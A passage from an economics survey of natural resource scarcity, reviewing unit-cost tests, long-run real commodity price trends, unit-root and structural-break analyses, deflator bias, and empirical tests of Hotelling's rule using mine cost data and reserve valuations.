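| Minerals | 285 | 168 | 96 | 45 |
| Sawlogs | 59 | 108 | 104 | 90 |
| **Labour per unit, relative to the rest of the economy** | | | | |
| Agriculture | 93 | 91 | 89 | 77 |
| Minerals | 176 | 133 | 93 | 65 |
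| Sawlogs | 36 | 86 | 101 | 130 |

The results for minerals contradicted both hypotheses. The labour and capital needed per unit of output fell by 78 percent, compared with 50 percent in the rest of the economy, and most of the decline came after 1919. Costs in fishing also fell.

In agriculture, the labour and capital used per unit of output fell by half, which contradicts the strong hypothesis. But by 1957 the same labour and capital could make twice as much in other industries as in the late nineteenth century, so Americans gave up about the same quantity of other goods as before to get one more unit of food. Barnett and van Muiswinkel recognised this as a criticism of the strong test, because a day's work is a poor measure of sacrifice if its value keeps rising. On the weak test, agriculture showed no change relative to other industries when both labour and capital were counted, and improved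 when only labour was.

Forestry was the exception, though the two tests give different results after 1919. The labour needed per sawlog rose by 83 percent up to 1919 and then declined somewhat. Relative to labour costs elsewhere, it rose by another 50 percent after 1919, because logging did not share in the productivity gains of other industries. This later increase might reflect poorer or more remote trees, or slow technical progress in logging.

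### Why costs fell

*Concepts and Measures of Natural Resource Scarcity* (Hall and Hall, 1984) summarises the reasons Barnett and Morse gave for the decline: new technology, discoveries, imports, economies of scale and the substitution of plentiful materials for scarce ones.

In the classical argument, society can rank its resources from best to worst and uses them in that order. Barnett replied that the ranking changes as people learn. People began using copper and tin early, iron later, and light metals such as aluminium last. Trade barriers, distance and ownership also kept people from using the best resources first. European nobles, for example, kept good land as hunting preserves.

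The quality of a resource does not always decline smoothly, either. Barnett pointed to magnesium in seawater and to taconite, a low-grade iron ore, which both exist in huge quantities of fairly even quality. Once producers learn to use such a source cheaply, they can expand output for a long time without turning to lower-quality sources.

In his chapter of Smith's 1979 volume, Stiglitz suggested another way to check the role of substitution. If producers find it hard to replace a resource that is becoming scarcer, its price rises proportionally more than its use falls, so payments for it take up a growing share of national income. No such share had risen dramatically over the previous century. Payments for land once made up as much as 50 percent of national income, but by the 1970s their share was far smaller, even though there were many more people per acre.

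A pessimist could answer that substitution may become harder once a resource is really scarce, and no past data cover that situation. Stiglitz suspected that the statistical errors were large enough for both sides to keep arguing. Barnett and Morse's record doesn't cover extreme scarcity either, since it shows only how Americans coped with the scarcities they met.

### Later tests

Barnett extended the American series to 1970 in the same volume, and added minerals and farm products from other countries and world regions. Krautkraemer reported that labour per unit of output continued to fall strongly in the United States, while labour and capital combined fell more slowly. There was weak evidence that some resource prices had risen relative to other prices in the 1960s, but Barnett still concluded that resources were not becoming scarcer, with timber again a possible exception.

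Two papers supported him. Johnson, Bell and Bennett (1980), in *Natural resource scarcity*, updated the unit costs for all four sectors and found no case for public action on grounds of scarcity alone. Johnson and Bennett (1980), in *Increasing resource scarcity*, compared the yearly growth of unit costs after 1957 with the earlier record and found that scarcity was mostly decreasing.

Hall and Hall reached a different conclusion after adding data for the 1970s. For each American resource, they fitted a trend to unit cost and to real price from 1960 to 1980. They let the trend change in 1969 and added a one-time jump in 1974, after the oil embargo, to capture the effect of OPEC. A rising trend in the 1970s would then indicate growing scarcity. They tried three deflators and two forms of the equation, and called a result significant only if it held in every version.

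Unit costs for coal and for oil and gas fell in the 1960s and rose significantly in the 1970s. Unit costs in farming kept falling, though more slowly. The relative price of forest products rose significantly in the 1970s. Fish prices fluctuated too much to show a trend.

Hall and Hall thought that growing scarcity, as well as OPEC, produced the energy crisis. The best evidence for this is from before the embargo. Real coal prices rose by 64 to 74 percent between 1966 and 1973, depending on the deflator, and the unit costs of coal and electricity had also begun to rise before OPEC acted. But the jump in coal prices after 1974 seemed to them to reflect a change in market structure more than scarcity.

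Their statistical method cannot cleanly separate the effect of geology from that of OPEC. It treats OPEC's influence as a single jump in 1974, so any further effect, including that of the 1979 oil shock, becomes part of the trend they interpret as scarcity. They also estimated five coefficients from only 21 yearly observations. Their finding that energy became more costly to obtain is sounder than their division of the increase between the two causes.

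Barnett had attributed part of the rise in energy prices to environmental and safety rules. Hall and Hall answered that the rules made companies pay for the scarce capacity of air and water to absorb waste, which they had previously used for free. On this view, the older cost figures had been too low. By 1980, Barnett and van Muiswinkel agreed that the cost of minerals should include environmental damage from mining and refining, although they still described some restrictions as products of a reforming crusade that had ignored their effect on supply. Even so, the unit cost of coal rose by about 50 percent in the 1970s, much more than Barnett's own estimate of the cost of controlling pollution.

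The rise in energy costs did not carry over into a general upward trend for metals. *Scarcity and Growth Revisited*, a later study with the same title as Barnett's 1979 chapter, examined unit costs and relative prices for seven metals from the 1960s to the 1980s. Only silver and iron showed any sign of a change in trend, and the change in silver's was temporary.

### Whether unit cost can warn of exhaustion

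Brown and Field objected in 1978 that unit cost is a backward-looking measure. As Fisher also noted, it can stay low until a resource runs out. If machinery keeps improving, it can even fall until the day a mine closes.

Johnson, Bell and Bennett defended unit cost on practical grounds, arguing that researchers could check for its theoretical weaknesses and that the available data had fewer defects than those for other indexes. That is a good reason to use unit cost to study the past, but data on past costs do not show what resource owners expect for the future.

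Hall and Hall thought the two sides were arguing about different kinds of scarcity. They divided Barnett's Malthusian and Ricardian types further, according to what makes extraction costs rise, and worked out which indicator suits each:

| Type | What limits supply | What the price contains | Suitable indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ricardian flow | No fixed total, but faster extraction costs more | Unit cost | Unit cost |
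| Ricardian stock | No fixed total, but cost rises with speed and with past extraction | Unit cost, plus the present value of higher costs later | Price |
| Malthusian stock | A fixed total of uniform quality, extracted at constant cost | Unit cost, plus the value of the future use given up | Scarcity rent |
| Malthusian flow | A fixed total, with cost rising as in the Ricardian stock case | Unit cost, plus both of the amounts above | Price |

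In the Ricardian stock case, unit cost can lag behind the price. Suppose that digging one more tonne today deepens a mine and adds 50 cents to its running costs in every later year. At 5 percent interest, those future costs are worth $10 today, so the price has to exceed the current cost by $10. Today's unit cost includes none of that $10, and the extra cost enters the series only as it is incurred, at 50 cents a year.

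Hall and Hall concluded that Barnett and Morse had relied on a Ricardian flow model, for which unit cost is the right measure, while Brown and Field had impending exhaustion in mind. This distinction leaves open which model fits a given resource. Barnett had argued that a fixed physical total does not by itself make a resource scarce, since Adam and Eve lived in a limited world without shortage. Unit cost is an adequate measure if a cheap substitute arrives before the fixed total matters, but otherwise Brown and Field's objection stands.

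Unit cost also gives no warning of a deliberate cut in supply. The real cost of finding and producing foreign oil fell for more than half a century. According to Barnett and van Muiswinkel, Middle Eastern oil cost less than a dollar a barrel to find and produce, and sometimes only ten cents. Importing countries came to rely on this cheap oil, which gave OPEC the opportunity to cut supply. The cost data were correct, but they didn't show who controlled the wells, and the price of oil in 1974 depended on that control.

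### Energy and other omitted inputs

A miner who replaces ten workers with a diesel-powered shovel uses less labour, somewhat more capital and much more fuel. Barnett and Morse's measure of unit cost includes the labour and capital but omits the fuel. Hall and Hall, drawing on work by Richard Norgaard, added that it leaves out materials such as water, pesticides and lumber, as well as public roads, education and research.

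They suspected that this explained an odd result in their own study. The unit cost of nonferrous metals rose in the 1960s and fell in the 1970s, just as energy was becoming expensive. The figures for coal had a similar problem, because production was moving to western states and unit cost left out the added cost of transporting coal farther to customers.

Cleveland's *Natural Resource Scarcity and Economic Growth Revisited* re-examined American mining, forestry, fishing and agriculture from a biophysical point of view, with energy as the key input. According to Krautkraemer's summary, output per unit of energy in mining rose from 1919 to the mid-1950s, then fell to half its peak. In agriculture, it declined from 1910 to 1973, then improved after energy prices rose.

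From 1919 to 1957, when most of the decline in mineral costs took place, miners used less energy per unit of output as well as less labour and capital. Barnett and Morse's omission of energy therefore cannot explain away their main result for minerals. It weakens their farm figures more, since farmers used more energy per unit throughout most of the period. It also weakens the updates to 1970, because by then miners were using more energy per unit.

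Barnett and van Muiswinkel proposed measuring net output, which subtracts the contribution of energy and other purchased materials. This would solve part of the problem, but it would still not account for the free use of public roads or research. Barnett had used relative prices as a second check because they include all the inputs that companies pay for. He suggested that purchased inputs might explain why labour productivity in mining improved so much after the First World War while mineral prices stayed well above their earlier level.

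### Technical progress and the quality of resources

Unit cost depends on both the quality of the remaining resources and how well people can extract them, which may be moving in opposite directions. In Slade's account of copper, better methods outweighed falling ore grades for decades. A falling unit cost therefore does not show that ore quality has held steady, or that new methods will arrive soon enough to offset further declines.

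Barnett and Morse meant the weak hypothesis to deal with this by subtracting the progress that all industries share. It works only if technology advances at the same pace in mining as elsewhere. If mining technology improves faster than average for fifty years, mining's relative cost can fall even while its ore deteriorates. If logging technology improves more slowly than average, timber can look scarce even though the trees are no worse.

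Measurement adds a bias in the same direction for mining. Vickrey pointed out that copper stays much the same over the decades, while cars and refrigerators improve in ways that output statistics partly miss. Manufacturing productivity therefore grows faster than measured, and mining looks better by comparison than it should.

Barnett regarded discoveries and new uses for old materials as part of resource availability, so he did not want to remove all the effects of knowledge from his measure. The economist Jaroslav Vanek had suggested to him defining growing scarcity as a rise in the relative price, which would make the assumption of equal progress unnecessary. Barnett accepted the logic but kept his more complicated version because he thought a definition would discourage people from asking why prices and productivity had moved.

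The answers are reasonable if the question is whether Americans found minerals easier to obtain in 1957 than in 1870, which they did. But predicting the next fifty years requires knowing how much of the improvement came from technology and whether it can continue, and unit cost does not isolate technology's contribution. V. Kerry Smith, who edited the 1979 volume, tested the trends in relative prices up to 1973 in *Measuring natural resource scarcity* (1978) and concluded that the empirical evidence alone could not establish whether natural resources were becoming scarcer.

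## Long-run real commodity prices

V. Kerry Smith's doubts about the evidence came from testing whether a single trend described the whole price record, in a 1979 paper titled *Natural resource scarcity* (also the title of the study by Johnson, Bell and Bennett). One of his tests, the cusum test, fits a trend to the early years, forecasts the next year's price, adds that year to the data and repeats, keeping a running total of the forecast errors. The total stays near zero if the trend is stable and drifts away from zero if the trend has changed. Another test, Quandt's ratio, compares one trend for the whole period with two separate trends, trying each possible dividing year.

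Smith examined price indexes for four groups of resources. According to Slade, he found an unstable trend in all four. The slope for minerals was negative at first and gradually rose to zero.

Slade thought the slope kept changing because the true path was curved. She took the real prices of eleven metals and fuels from 1870, or the first available year, to 1978, using the American wholesale price index as the deflator. To each of these, and to an overall index of minerals, she fitted a straight line and then a quadratic curve:

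P = a + bt + ct²

If b is negative and c is positive, the price falls and then rises, with its lowest point at t = −b/(2c). For copper, b was −1.9 and c was 0.0070, with t counted in years from 1800. The lowest point therefore comes after 136 years, in 1936.

The linear trends sloped up for some resources and down for others, and only seven of the twelve slopes were significant at the 90 percent level. All twelve quadratic trends were U-shaped, as Slade's theory predicted, and the curvature was significant for every resource except lead. The U-shape was barely visible in the overall index because the curves reached their low points at different dates, early for tin and coal and late for aluminium. By 1978 every fitted curve had passed its lowest point, and Slade concluded that nonrenewable resources were becoming scarce.

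That conclusion depends heavily on the 1970s, the last decade in Slade's data. Once a quadratic curve turns upward, it keeps rising at an increasing rate. Her curve for copper implied an increase of about 16 cents a pound, in 1967 prices, between 1978 and 2000. Instead, real commodity prices mostly fell for the next two decades.

### Prices that return to a trend and prices that wander

Suppose a strike pushes the price of a tonne of copper $100 above its trend. Call the gap between price and trend e, and this year's new shock u. Then

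e<sub>t</sub> = βe<sub>t−1</sub> + u<sub>t</sub>

If β is 0.5 and there are no further shocks, the gap is $50 after one year and about $3 after five. If β is 1, the gap stays at $100 until another shock changes it. Economists say such a series has a unit root, which means the price has no tendency to return to a particular level or trend.

Slade's own estimates showed signs of this problem. In the straight-line fits, the correlation between one year's error and the next was 0.98 for silver and 1.0 for natural gas. With errors this persistent, ordinary significance tests are unreliable, because a wandering series can appear to follow a trend for decades. Slade defended the U-shaped paths in *Noninformative trends in natural resource commodity prices* (1985), but by 1988 she too had found that resource prices wander.

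Wandering also makes the long-run direction of a price very hard to estimate, because the average growth rate depends only on the first and last prices. If yearly changes have a standard deviation of 15 percent, the standard error of average growth over a century is 15/√100, or 1.5 percentage points. An economist with a hundred years of data could not reliably distinguish a real price that tends to rise by 1 percent a year, enough to nearly triple it over the century, from one that tends to fall by 1 percent a year. Reducing the standard error to half a percentage point would take 900 years of data.

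In *Natural resource prices*, Berck and Roberts (1995) strongly predicted rising prices when they assumed that prices return to a trend, but found only a weak presumption of a rise when they assumed that prices wander without returning to one. Their tests favoured the second assumption, so they saw little reason to expect an upturn.

Robert Pindyck took a middle position in 1999, using up to 127 years of prices for oil, coal and natural gas. In his model, prices return to a trend line whose level and slope shift unpredictably. He found that the return could take as long as a decade. A forecaster can therefore expect an unusually high price to fall part of the way back, but cannot know where the trend will be in twenty years.

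Lee, List and Strazicich (2005), in *Nonrenewable Resource Prices*, challenged the evidence for unit roots. They argued that earlier economists had mistaken a few large, lasting changes for constant wandering. If a war permanently raises the price of a metal that otherwise stays close to its trend, a test that doesn't account for the war will tend to indicate a unit root. They therefore allowed for structural breaks, which are abrupt changes in the level and slope of the trend. They tried every possible pair of break years, excluding the ends of each series, and kept the pair that gave the strongest evidence against a unit root. To allow for this search, they required stronger evidence than usual.

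Their data covered eleven metals and fuels, mostly from 1870 to 1990. The more flexible tests rejected a unit root more often:

| Trend | Breaks allowed | Series (of 11) in which they rejected a unit root at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | None | 5 |
| Linear | One | 7 |
| Linear | Two | 8 |
| Quadratic | One | 9 |
| Quadratic | Two | 9 |

Tests that allowed for two breaks and linear trends rejected a unit root in all eleven series at the looser 10 percent level. Fifteen of the 22 breaks came around the two world wars, the Depression or the energy crisis of the early 1970s. A break in coal prices in 1902 coincided with a five-month strike by 100,000 American miners. After the last break, seven of the eleven trends sloped downward, whereas Slade had found all her curves rising.

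Lee and colleagues reached a different result from Berck and Roberts partly because they used longer series. Berck and Roberts used only the years from 1940 to 1976 or 1991, and when Lee and colleagues cut their own series to the same years, they too failed to reject a unit root. In 1997, Ahrens and Sharma used the same eleven full series and allowed one break at a date chosen in advance. They found that six series returned to a trend and five did not, a result between those of the other two studies.

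I would not read the result as showing that prices are predictable.

A break is a permanent shock, and Lee and colleagues acknowledged that a wandering series can be hard to distinguish from a trend with breaks. Someone watching prices in 1973 could not have known whether that year's jump was a break or a temporary disturbance. The fitted trends also do not predict when the next break will come.

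They also fitted several models to the prices of eight metals from 1900 to 1990 and used them to predict prices up to 2002, again with mixed results. Models with breaks in the trend mostly gave the best forecasts for aluminium, copper, iron and lead. Trends without breaks did better for nickel and zinc, and models in which prices wander randomly rather than return to a trend did better for silver and tin.

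### Why the tests fit Hotelling's rule badly

Hotelling's rule predicts steady growth in the scarcity rent, which may be a small part of the price. Suppose a metal always costs $98 a tonne to extract, and the rent starts at $2 and grows by 5 percent a year. The price rises from $100 to about $103 after 20 years and $112 after 40, an average of 0.3 percent a year. If the price also follows a random walk with yearly shocks of 15 percent, the standard error of the average growth rate over 40 years is about 2.4 percentage points, roughly eight times the growth rate itself. After 80 years, however, the growing rent would nearly double the price.

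The shape of the fitted trend is another problem. In his 1978 paper, Smith used a flexible formula that covered both constant yearly changes in dollars and constant percentage changes. Slade pointed out that the slope in that formula can never change sign, so Smith could not have detected a price that fell and then rose. A quadratic trend can change direction, but it has to do so at some point, even if the real price never will.

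Unit root tests also cannot confirm or refute Hotelling's rule, because the theory is consistent with either result. It produces a smooth price path if owners know the stock and future costs, but it can produce a wandering one, with a unit root, if discoveries and inventions keep surprising them.

### Weights, end years and starting dates

David Jacks, an economist at the National University of Singapore, maintains perhaps the broadest collection of long commodity price series. An early edition, which MINING.COM described in *160-year study of real commodity prices sees beginning of the end*, covered 30 commodities. *From Boom to Bust* (Jacks, 2017) covered 40 from 1850 to 2015, and *From boom to bust* (Jacks, 2024) extended the data to 42 commodities and to 2023.

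Jacks weights each commodity in his index by its share of the total value of production. The early figures use 2011 shares, and the later ones use 1975 shares. The 2015 figures for 1900 and 1975 below follow from his yearly growth rates.

| Commodities | Weights | Data end | Rise since 1900 | Since 1950 | Since 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2011 | early 2010s | 252% | 192% | 46% |
| 40 | 1975 | 2015 | about 23% | 34% | about 5% |
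| 42 | 1975 | 2023 | 41% | 47% | 16% |

Both the weights and the end year changed between the first and last rows, but comparing the columns helps to separate their effects. Changing only the end year would multiply the final price level by the same factor for every starting date. Measured from 1900, prices rose 252 percent in the early edition, to 3.52 times their initial level, and 41 percent in the newest edition, to 1.41 times. The early edition's final level is therefore 2.5 times the newest edition's. That ratio is 2 when measured from 1950 and 1.26 when measured from 1975.

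The end year can explain a factor of at most about 1.26, unless the 2011 weights lowered the figure since 1975. That is unlikely, because those weights favour goods whose prices had risen. The weights and the choice of commodities must explain the rest, a factor of at least 1.6 since 1950 and 2 since 1900. In the last two rows, which use the same weights, the final level is only 10 to 15 percent higher in 2023 than in 2015.

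Value equals price times quantity, so a commodity that has become expensive tends to have a large share of production by value. Petroleum's share in Jacks's sample was 24 percent in 1975 and 36 percent in 2011. Suppose its real price had quadrupled while all other prices had fallen by 30 percent. The same price changes would raise the index by 49 percent with the 1975 weight and by 89 percent with the 2011 weight.

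Jacks therefore considered the 2011 weights unsatisfactory. He also rejected equal weights, which would make rye, with $5.6 billion of production in 2011, as important as petroleum, with $3.16 trillion. Weights from before 1975 are also flawed, because governments then controlled some major prices. The US Treasury fixed the price of gold from 1934 to 1972, and the Texas Railroad Commission largely determined the oil price until 1973. Jacks described the 1975 weights as a rough compromise.

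The selection of commodities can change the direction of the trend. Cashin and McDermott found in 2002 that real commodity prices had fallen by roughly 1 percent a year since the mid-nineteenth century. Jacks explained that they had weighted 18 commodities by imports rather than production, and included only metals and "soft" commodities such as coffee, cotton and sugar. Soft commodities have fallen the most in price.

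He distinguished more broadly between goods that people grow and goods that come out of the ground. Grain and soft commodity prices have fallen over the long run, while oil, natural gas and precious metals have become more expensive. Prices of other metals and minerals vary, with copper and nickel trending upward since 1950 and aluminium, iron ore and lead declining since 1900. The upward trend for goods from the ground is much weaker when energy is excluded. A study quoted in Conversable Economist's *Global commodity markets* (2023) likewise found that real metal prices had fluctuated around a fairly flat trend for a century, while farm prices fell. A modest rise in the overall index is therefore poor evidence that minerals in general are running short.

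The measured trend also depends on the starting date. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that the real prices of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten would not rise over ten years, and he won because all five fell. In *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, Kirchner (2025) found that chromium, copper and nickel were more expensive in 2010 than in 1980. Using Jacks's data updated to 2024, Kirchner also found that the 42-commodity index was below its 1980 level, whereas Jacks had estimated a 16 percent rise between 1975 and 2023.

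### How the deflator can reverse a trend

All these results depend on how inflation is measured. Price indexes tend to overstate it, partly because statisticians miss some improvements in quality, the problem Vickrey raised about output figures. Dividing the price of copper by an index that rises too fast makes copper's real price appear to fall more, or rise less, than it actually did.

Svedberg and Tilton (2003) examined how correcting the deflator affects the trend in the real price of copper from 1870 to 2000. With an ordinary deflator, the trend was significantly downward. With a corrected one, the trend either disappeared or became significantly upward, depending on the size of the correction.

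A small yearly error can have this effect because it compounds. Suppose the measured real price of a metal halves over 130 years, a decline of about 0.5 percent a year. If the deflator overstates inflation by 1 percentage point a year, it ends up more than 3.6 times too high relative to the start, and the corrected real price has risen by about 80 percent.

Svedberg and Tilton (2011) credited Cuddington (2010), in a reply that shares the title of his paper, *Long-term trends in the Real real prices of primary commodities*, with several important extensions of the method, including the use of a trend with constant percentage growth. With such a trend, the correction is made by adding the bias to the measured trend, so −0.5 percent a year with a bias of 1 percentage point becomes about +0.5 percent.

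Economists still have to decide how large the bias is. A minerals study published by the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED) plotted petroleum prices from 1870 to 1997, deflated by the producer price index and by two corrected versions that lower its annual growth by 0.75 and 1.25 percentage points. The smaller correction makes the ratio of the 1997 real price to the 1870 real price about 2.6 times as large as in the uncorrected series, and the larger one makes it about 4.8 times as large.

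Jacks used the consumer price index and noted that if it overstates inflation, his estimated price increases are too small. He got much the same results with other common deflators, such as the producer price index, but this is only partly reassuring because those indexes can also miss quality improvements. If the consumer price index overstated inflation by half a percentage point a year, the 47 percent increase he found since 1950 would become more than 110 percent.

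### Cycles that last for decades

Even with the right deflator, an analyst may mistake a long cycle for a trend. Jacks used a statistical filter to divide each price series into a long-run trend, swings lasting 20 to 70 years, and shorter movements. Across the 40 commodities, he counted 91 complete cycles in which the price rose at least 20 percent above its trend. Most took 10 to 20 years to peak and lasted less than 35 years in total.

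Jacks attributed the cycles to surges in demand during industrialisation and the growth of cities. Mines and wells cannot expand quickly enough, so prices rise and stay high for years. The high prices encourage exploration and new technology, and supply eventually catches up, often pushing prices below trend. Growth in the United States in the late nineteenth century, the rebuilding of Europe and Japan, and the two world wars contributed to past cycles. The overall index completed cycles from 1903 to 1932 and from 1965 to 1996. According to Jacks, another began in 1996, peaked in 2010 and was close to its low point by 2023.

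In this account, much of the extra income during the upswing is quasi-rent, which is temporary, but new mines and wells can take so long to build that the high prices look permanent. Slade's data ended during the upswing that began in the 1960s. An economist who starts a series around 2000, when many prices were at their lowest for decades, risks the same mistake, because part of the later rise was a recovery from that low.

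Shorter booms add more noise to the price record. Jacks identified 326, most of which peaked within a year of starting. During these booms, prices typically rose 25 to 75 percent more than the trend and the long cycle would imply.

Some economists doubt that the long cycles are real. Christopher Gilbert, whose work Scientia summarised, found little evidence for them but considerable evidence that much of the variation in prices is permanent. He pointed out that about 120 years of copper prices would cover only two cycles of 60 years, or three of 40. A filter that picks out swings of 20 to 70 years will also find some in any series that drifts randomly. The filter Jacks used assumes that prices have a unit root, and he cautioned that "cycle" did not imply regular or predictable movements. The cycle dates are therefore useful for describing past prices but not for predicting the next peak.

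### How technology can keep prices flat

Schwerhoff and Stuermer (2019), in *Non-Renewable Resources, Extraction Technology and Endogenous Growth*, found stable price trends for almost all major nonrenewable resources from 1700 to 2018, although extraction had increased enormously. In their model, technology can keep the price flat for as long as companies continue to find enough metal in poorer ore, whereas in Slade's theory it only postpones the rise in price.

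In their model, growing demand gives companies a reason to invest in technology for mining lower grades. Each further reduction in grade requires more research, but the Earth's crust also contains more metal at lower grades. In an earlier summary of the model, Stuermer and Schwerhoff explained that the research cost and the quantity of metal both grow exponentially as the grade falls, so the two effects offset each other. Each extra dollar of research therefore makes the same amount of metal available as the last.

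Suppose that $1 billion of research opens up ore containing 10 million tonnes of metal, or $100 a tonne. The next grade down requires $2 billion but contains 20 million tonnes, and the one after that $4 billion for 40 million, so research still costs $100 a tonne. If each new grade contained only 50 percent more metal than the last, the cost would rise to $133 a tonne and then $178.

| Grade of ore | Research cost | Metal if it doubles each time | Cost per tonne | Metal if it grows by half each time | Cost per tonne |
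|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1 billion | 10 million tonnes | $100 | 10 million tonnes | $100 |
| Second | $2 billion | 20 million tonnes | $100 | 15 million tonnes | $133 |
| Third | $4 billion | 40 million tonnes | $100 | 22.5 million tonnes | $178 |

In the model, faster growth in demand need not raise the long-run price, because it also leads to more research. This fits the historical record, in which demand has soared while many metal prices have stayed flat. But Schwerhoff and Stuermer designed the model to explain that record, so the record is not independent evidence for it. Measurements of how much metal lies at grades that nobody yet mines would be better evidence.

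For some metals, geologists do not know well how the amount in the ground varies with ore grade. The IIED study plotted two possibilities. If the quantity keeps growing as the grade falls, companies can keep moving to poorer ore at a steady cost. If there is a gap between mineable ores and the traces of metal in ordinary rock, costs may stay flat for generations and then rise steeply when companies reach the gap. Before that point, the two cases could produce the same price history, unless owners of the remaining ore foresaw the gap and held some back.

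## Scarcity rents measured in mines and in sales of reserves

If owners foresaw such a gap, their ore would gain value long before costs rose, which is why Brown and Field preferred rent as an indicator. But most mining companies own the ore they dig and also turn it into metal, so the first price outsiders see is the metal's.

Economists have tried to measure scarcity rents in two ways. Some estimate marginal cost from company or industry records and subtract it from the price. Others look at what investors pay for reserves, or for the companies that own them.

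### Estimates from cost data

Canadian nickel is the best-studied case. One company, International Nickel (INCO), dominated world supply and was the price leader from the 1950s to the 1970s. According to *On the empirical significance of the Hotelling rule*, a survey by the economist John Livernois, this allowed Stollery (1983) to model one firm instead of a whole industry. He estimated the demand curve INCO faced and its cost function, then used them to calculate its marginal revenue and marginal cost. The difference was his estimate of the rent for each year from 1947 to 1974. (Stanford University's *Depletable Resources*, an annotated bibliography, gives the years as 1946–49 and 1956–73.) The rent was a small fraction of the price, but it grew fairly steadily, roughly as Hotelling's rule predicts.

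Robert Cairns then noticed that Stollery's rent stayed at a fairly constant share of the price. A company that added the same percentage to its costs every year, without considering the future, would produce the same pattern, and neither economist could rule this out. In 2002 Ellis and Halvorsen estimated how much of INCO's margin came from market power and how much from scarcity. The margin was large, and most of it came from market power. The scarcity rent was about as small as Cairns's 1981 estimate of no more than 5 percent of the metal's value. A small rent is not surprising, since Canada's known nickel reserves were then about 70 times yearly extraction.

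Farrow (1985) had better data, but for only one mine. A company gave him confidential monthly records from an underground mine for January 1975 to December 1981. He estimated the rent for each month, then regressed its change on its level. If the rent grows at the interest rate, the coefficient should equal that rate. His estimate was negative in every version he tried, including those with different discount rates, price expectations and limits on the mine's capital.

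For companies that process their own ore, Halvorsen and Smith (1991), in *A Test of the Theory of Exhaustible Resources*, inferred the rent from the way ore replaces other inputs. Suppose a company wants to produce a fixed amount of metal. If it uses one more tonne of ore, it can process each tonne less thoroughly and save $50 of labour and capital. Digging the extra tonne costs $30, so the tonne in the ground is then worth $20 to the company. An economist can estimate this net saving without a price for ore by using a restricted cost function, which relates spending on labour and capital to the amounts of ore used and metal produced.

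They had first applied the idea to Canadian metal mining in *On Measuring Natural Resource Scarcity* (1984) and found that the value of ore in the ground had fallen substantially over time. The 1991 paper formally tested the theory on the same industry and strongly rejected it. Young (1992) examined 14 Canadian copper mines individually and also rejected the theory.

Chermak and Patrick (2001), in *A Microeconometric Test of the Theory of Exhaustible Resources*, extended Halvorsen and Smith's test to allow for the processing that natural gas needs before sale. They used monthly data from individual wells and, unlike Halvorsen and Smith, did not reject the theory. A year later, Chermak and Patrick applied Halvorsen and Smith's original approach to the same wells and again did not reject it, so the difference probably comes more from the data than from the method.

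In *A Test of the Theory of Nonrenewable Resources*, Malischek and Tode (2015) tried to allow for both exploration and market power, using quarterly data for 2002–2012 from Cameco, a Canadian uranium company. They estimated their model twice, once requiring the rent to follow its optimal path over time and once without that requirement. The two sets of estimates would have agreed if Cameco had planned its extraction optimally, but they differed sharply at every interest rate from 1 to 25 percent. The company's mark-up over marginal cost fell from about 70 percent of the price in the early years to about 30 percent by 2012, and little of the price could be attributed to scarcity rent.

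However, their estimate of the rent itself is hard to interpret. In their results, extracting 1 percent more uranium while final output stays the same raises the cost of labour and capital by almost 1.9 percent. By Halvorsen and Smith's reasoning, it should lower that cost, because otherwise the extra ore is worth nothing to the company.

Heal and Barrow (1980) used no cost data. They tested whether metal prices rise faster when interest rates are high, as they should if rent makes up much of the price. They found that metal prices responded more to changes in interest rates than to the level of those rates. This result fits Hotelling's rule poorly but does not refute it, because a change in the interest rate should shift the whole price path at once, and in a short series this shift is easier to see than a slightly steeper slope.

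### What a rejection rejects

All of these tests combine Hotelling's rule with assumptions about the form of the cost function, the discount rate, the degree of competition and how companies forecast prices. A rejection means that the rule or at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but it doesn't show which.

Measurement error is especially a problem because the rent is a small difference between two large numbers. If a metal sells for $100 and costs $95 to produce, overestimating the cost by 2 percent reduces the estimated rent from $5 to $3.10. Errors of that size, varying from month to month, would hide a growth rate of 5 percent a year. They could also help explain a negative coefficient like Farrow's, because the estimated rent tends to fall in the month after an overestimate, so high rents appear to lead to declines.

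New information also makes Hotelling's rule hard to test. Swierzbinski and Mendelsohn showed in 1989 that owners can expect the rent to grow at the rate the rule requires and still see it grow at a different rate, because exploration keeps changing their estimate of how much of the resource is left. The rule describes the growth owners expected, but tests on past data use the growth that occurred.

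Risk also affects how fast rents should grow. Investors accept a lower return on an asset that does well when their other assets do badly, so the rent on a resource with this property can grow more slowly than the interest rate. Slade and Thille (1997) added a risk adjustment, retested the rule on Young's 14 copper mines, and this time could not reject it. They warned against treating this as confirmation because their test had little power, so it could easily have failed to reject the rule even if the rule were false. Young and Ryan (1996) made a similar adjustment for Canadian lead, zinc, copper and silver, but it did not fully reconcile the model with past prices and costs.

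It is also possible that companies really do ignore scarcity rent. Cairns wrote that mining companies make no effort to include it in their output decisions and worry instead about market swings, new technology and costs. Malischek and Tode favoured an explanation Halvorsen had suggested in 2008, that a company loses very little by ignoring the rent when it is tiny. If so, the rejections are better evidence about the size of rents than about whether mine owners think ahead.

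### What investors pay for oil in the ground

A valuation at a single date avoids the problem of later surprises, since buyers pay for what they expect. In the simplest version of Hotelling's theory, it also needs no forecast. Because the rent grows at the rate of interest, every tonne is worth the same today whenever the owner extracts it, so

V = (P − C) × R

V is the value of the deposit, R is the quantity of reserves, and P − C is today's net price. Miller and Upton named this relationship the Hotelling Valuation Principle.

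Miller and Upton tested the Hotelling valuation principle in 1985 on American oil and gas producers. Companies rarely publish the prices at which they buy and sell reserves, so Miller and Upton started from each company's stock market value and adjusted it for other assets and debts. They divided the result by the company's reserves and regressed this value per unit on the net price. The principle predicts a coefficient of 1, and they estimated about 0.9, which was not statistically different from 1. Livernois noted that economists often cite this as the most successful test of Hotelling's rule. In a second paper the same year, they used updated data and the coefficient fell to 0.5.

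Actual sales supported the lower figure. The oil economist Morris Adelman studied them repeatedly and found that a barrel of reserves sold for about half its net price. He also quoted an oil industry rule of thumb that a developed reserve is worth a third of the wellhead price, or about half the price after operating costs, royalties and taxes. G. C. Watkins found in 1992 that the principle significantly overvalued oil and gas reserves. Cairns and Davis (1998) found a coefficient of about 0.7 for sales of gold reserves.

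In *Mineral depletion, with special reference to petroleum*, Adelman concluded that two parts of the accepted theory were false: that net prices grow at the rate of interest, and that net price equals value in the ground. He thought of mineral reserves as a stock that companies keep adding to, at some cost, rather than a fixed stock to divide between dates. In his view, the price depends on the uncertain balance between diminishing returns and growing knowledge.

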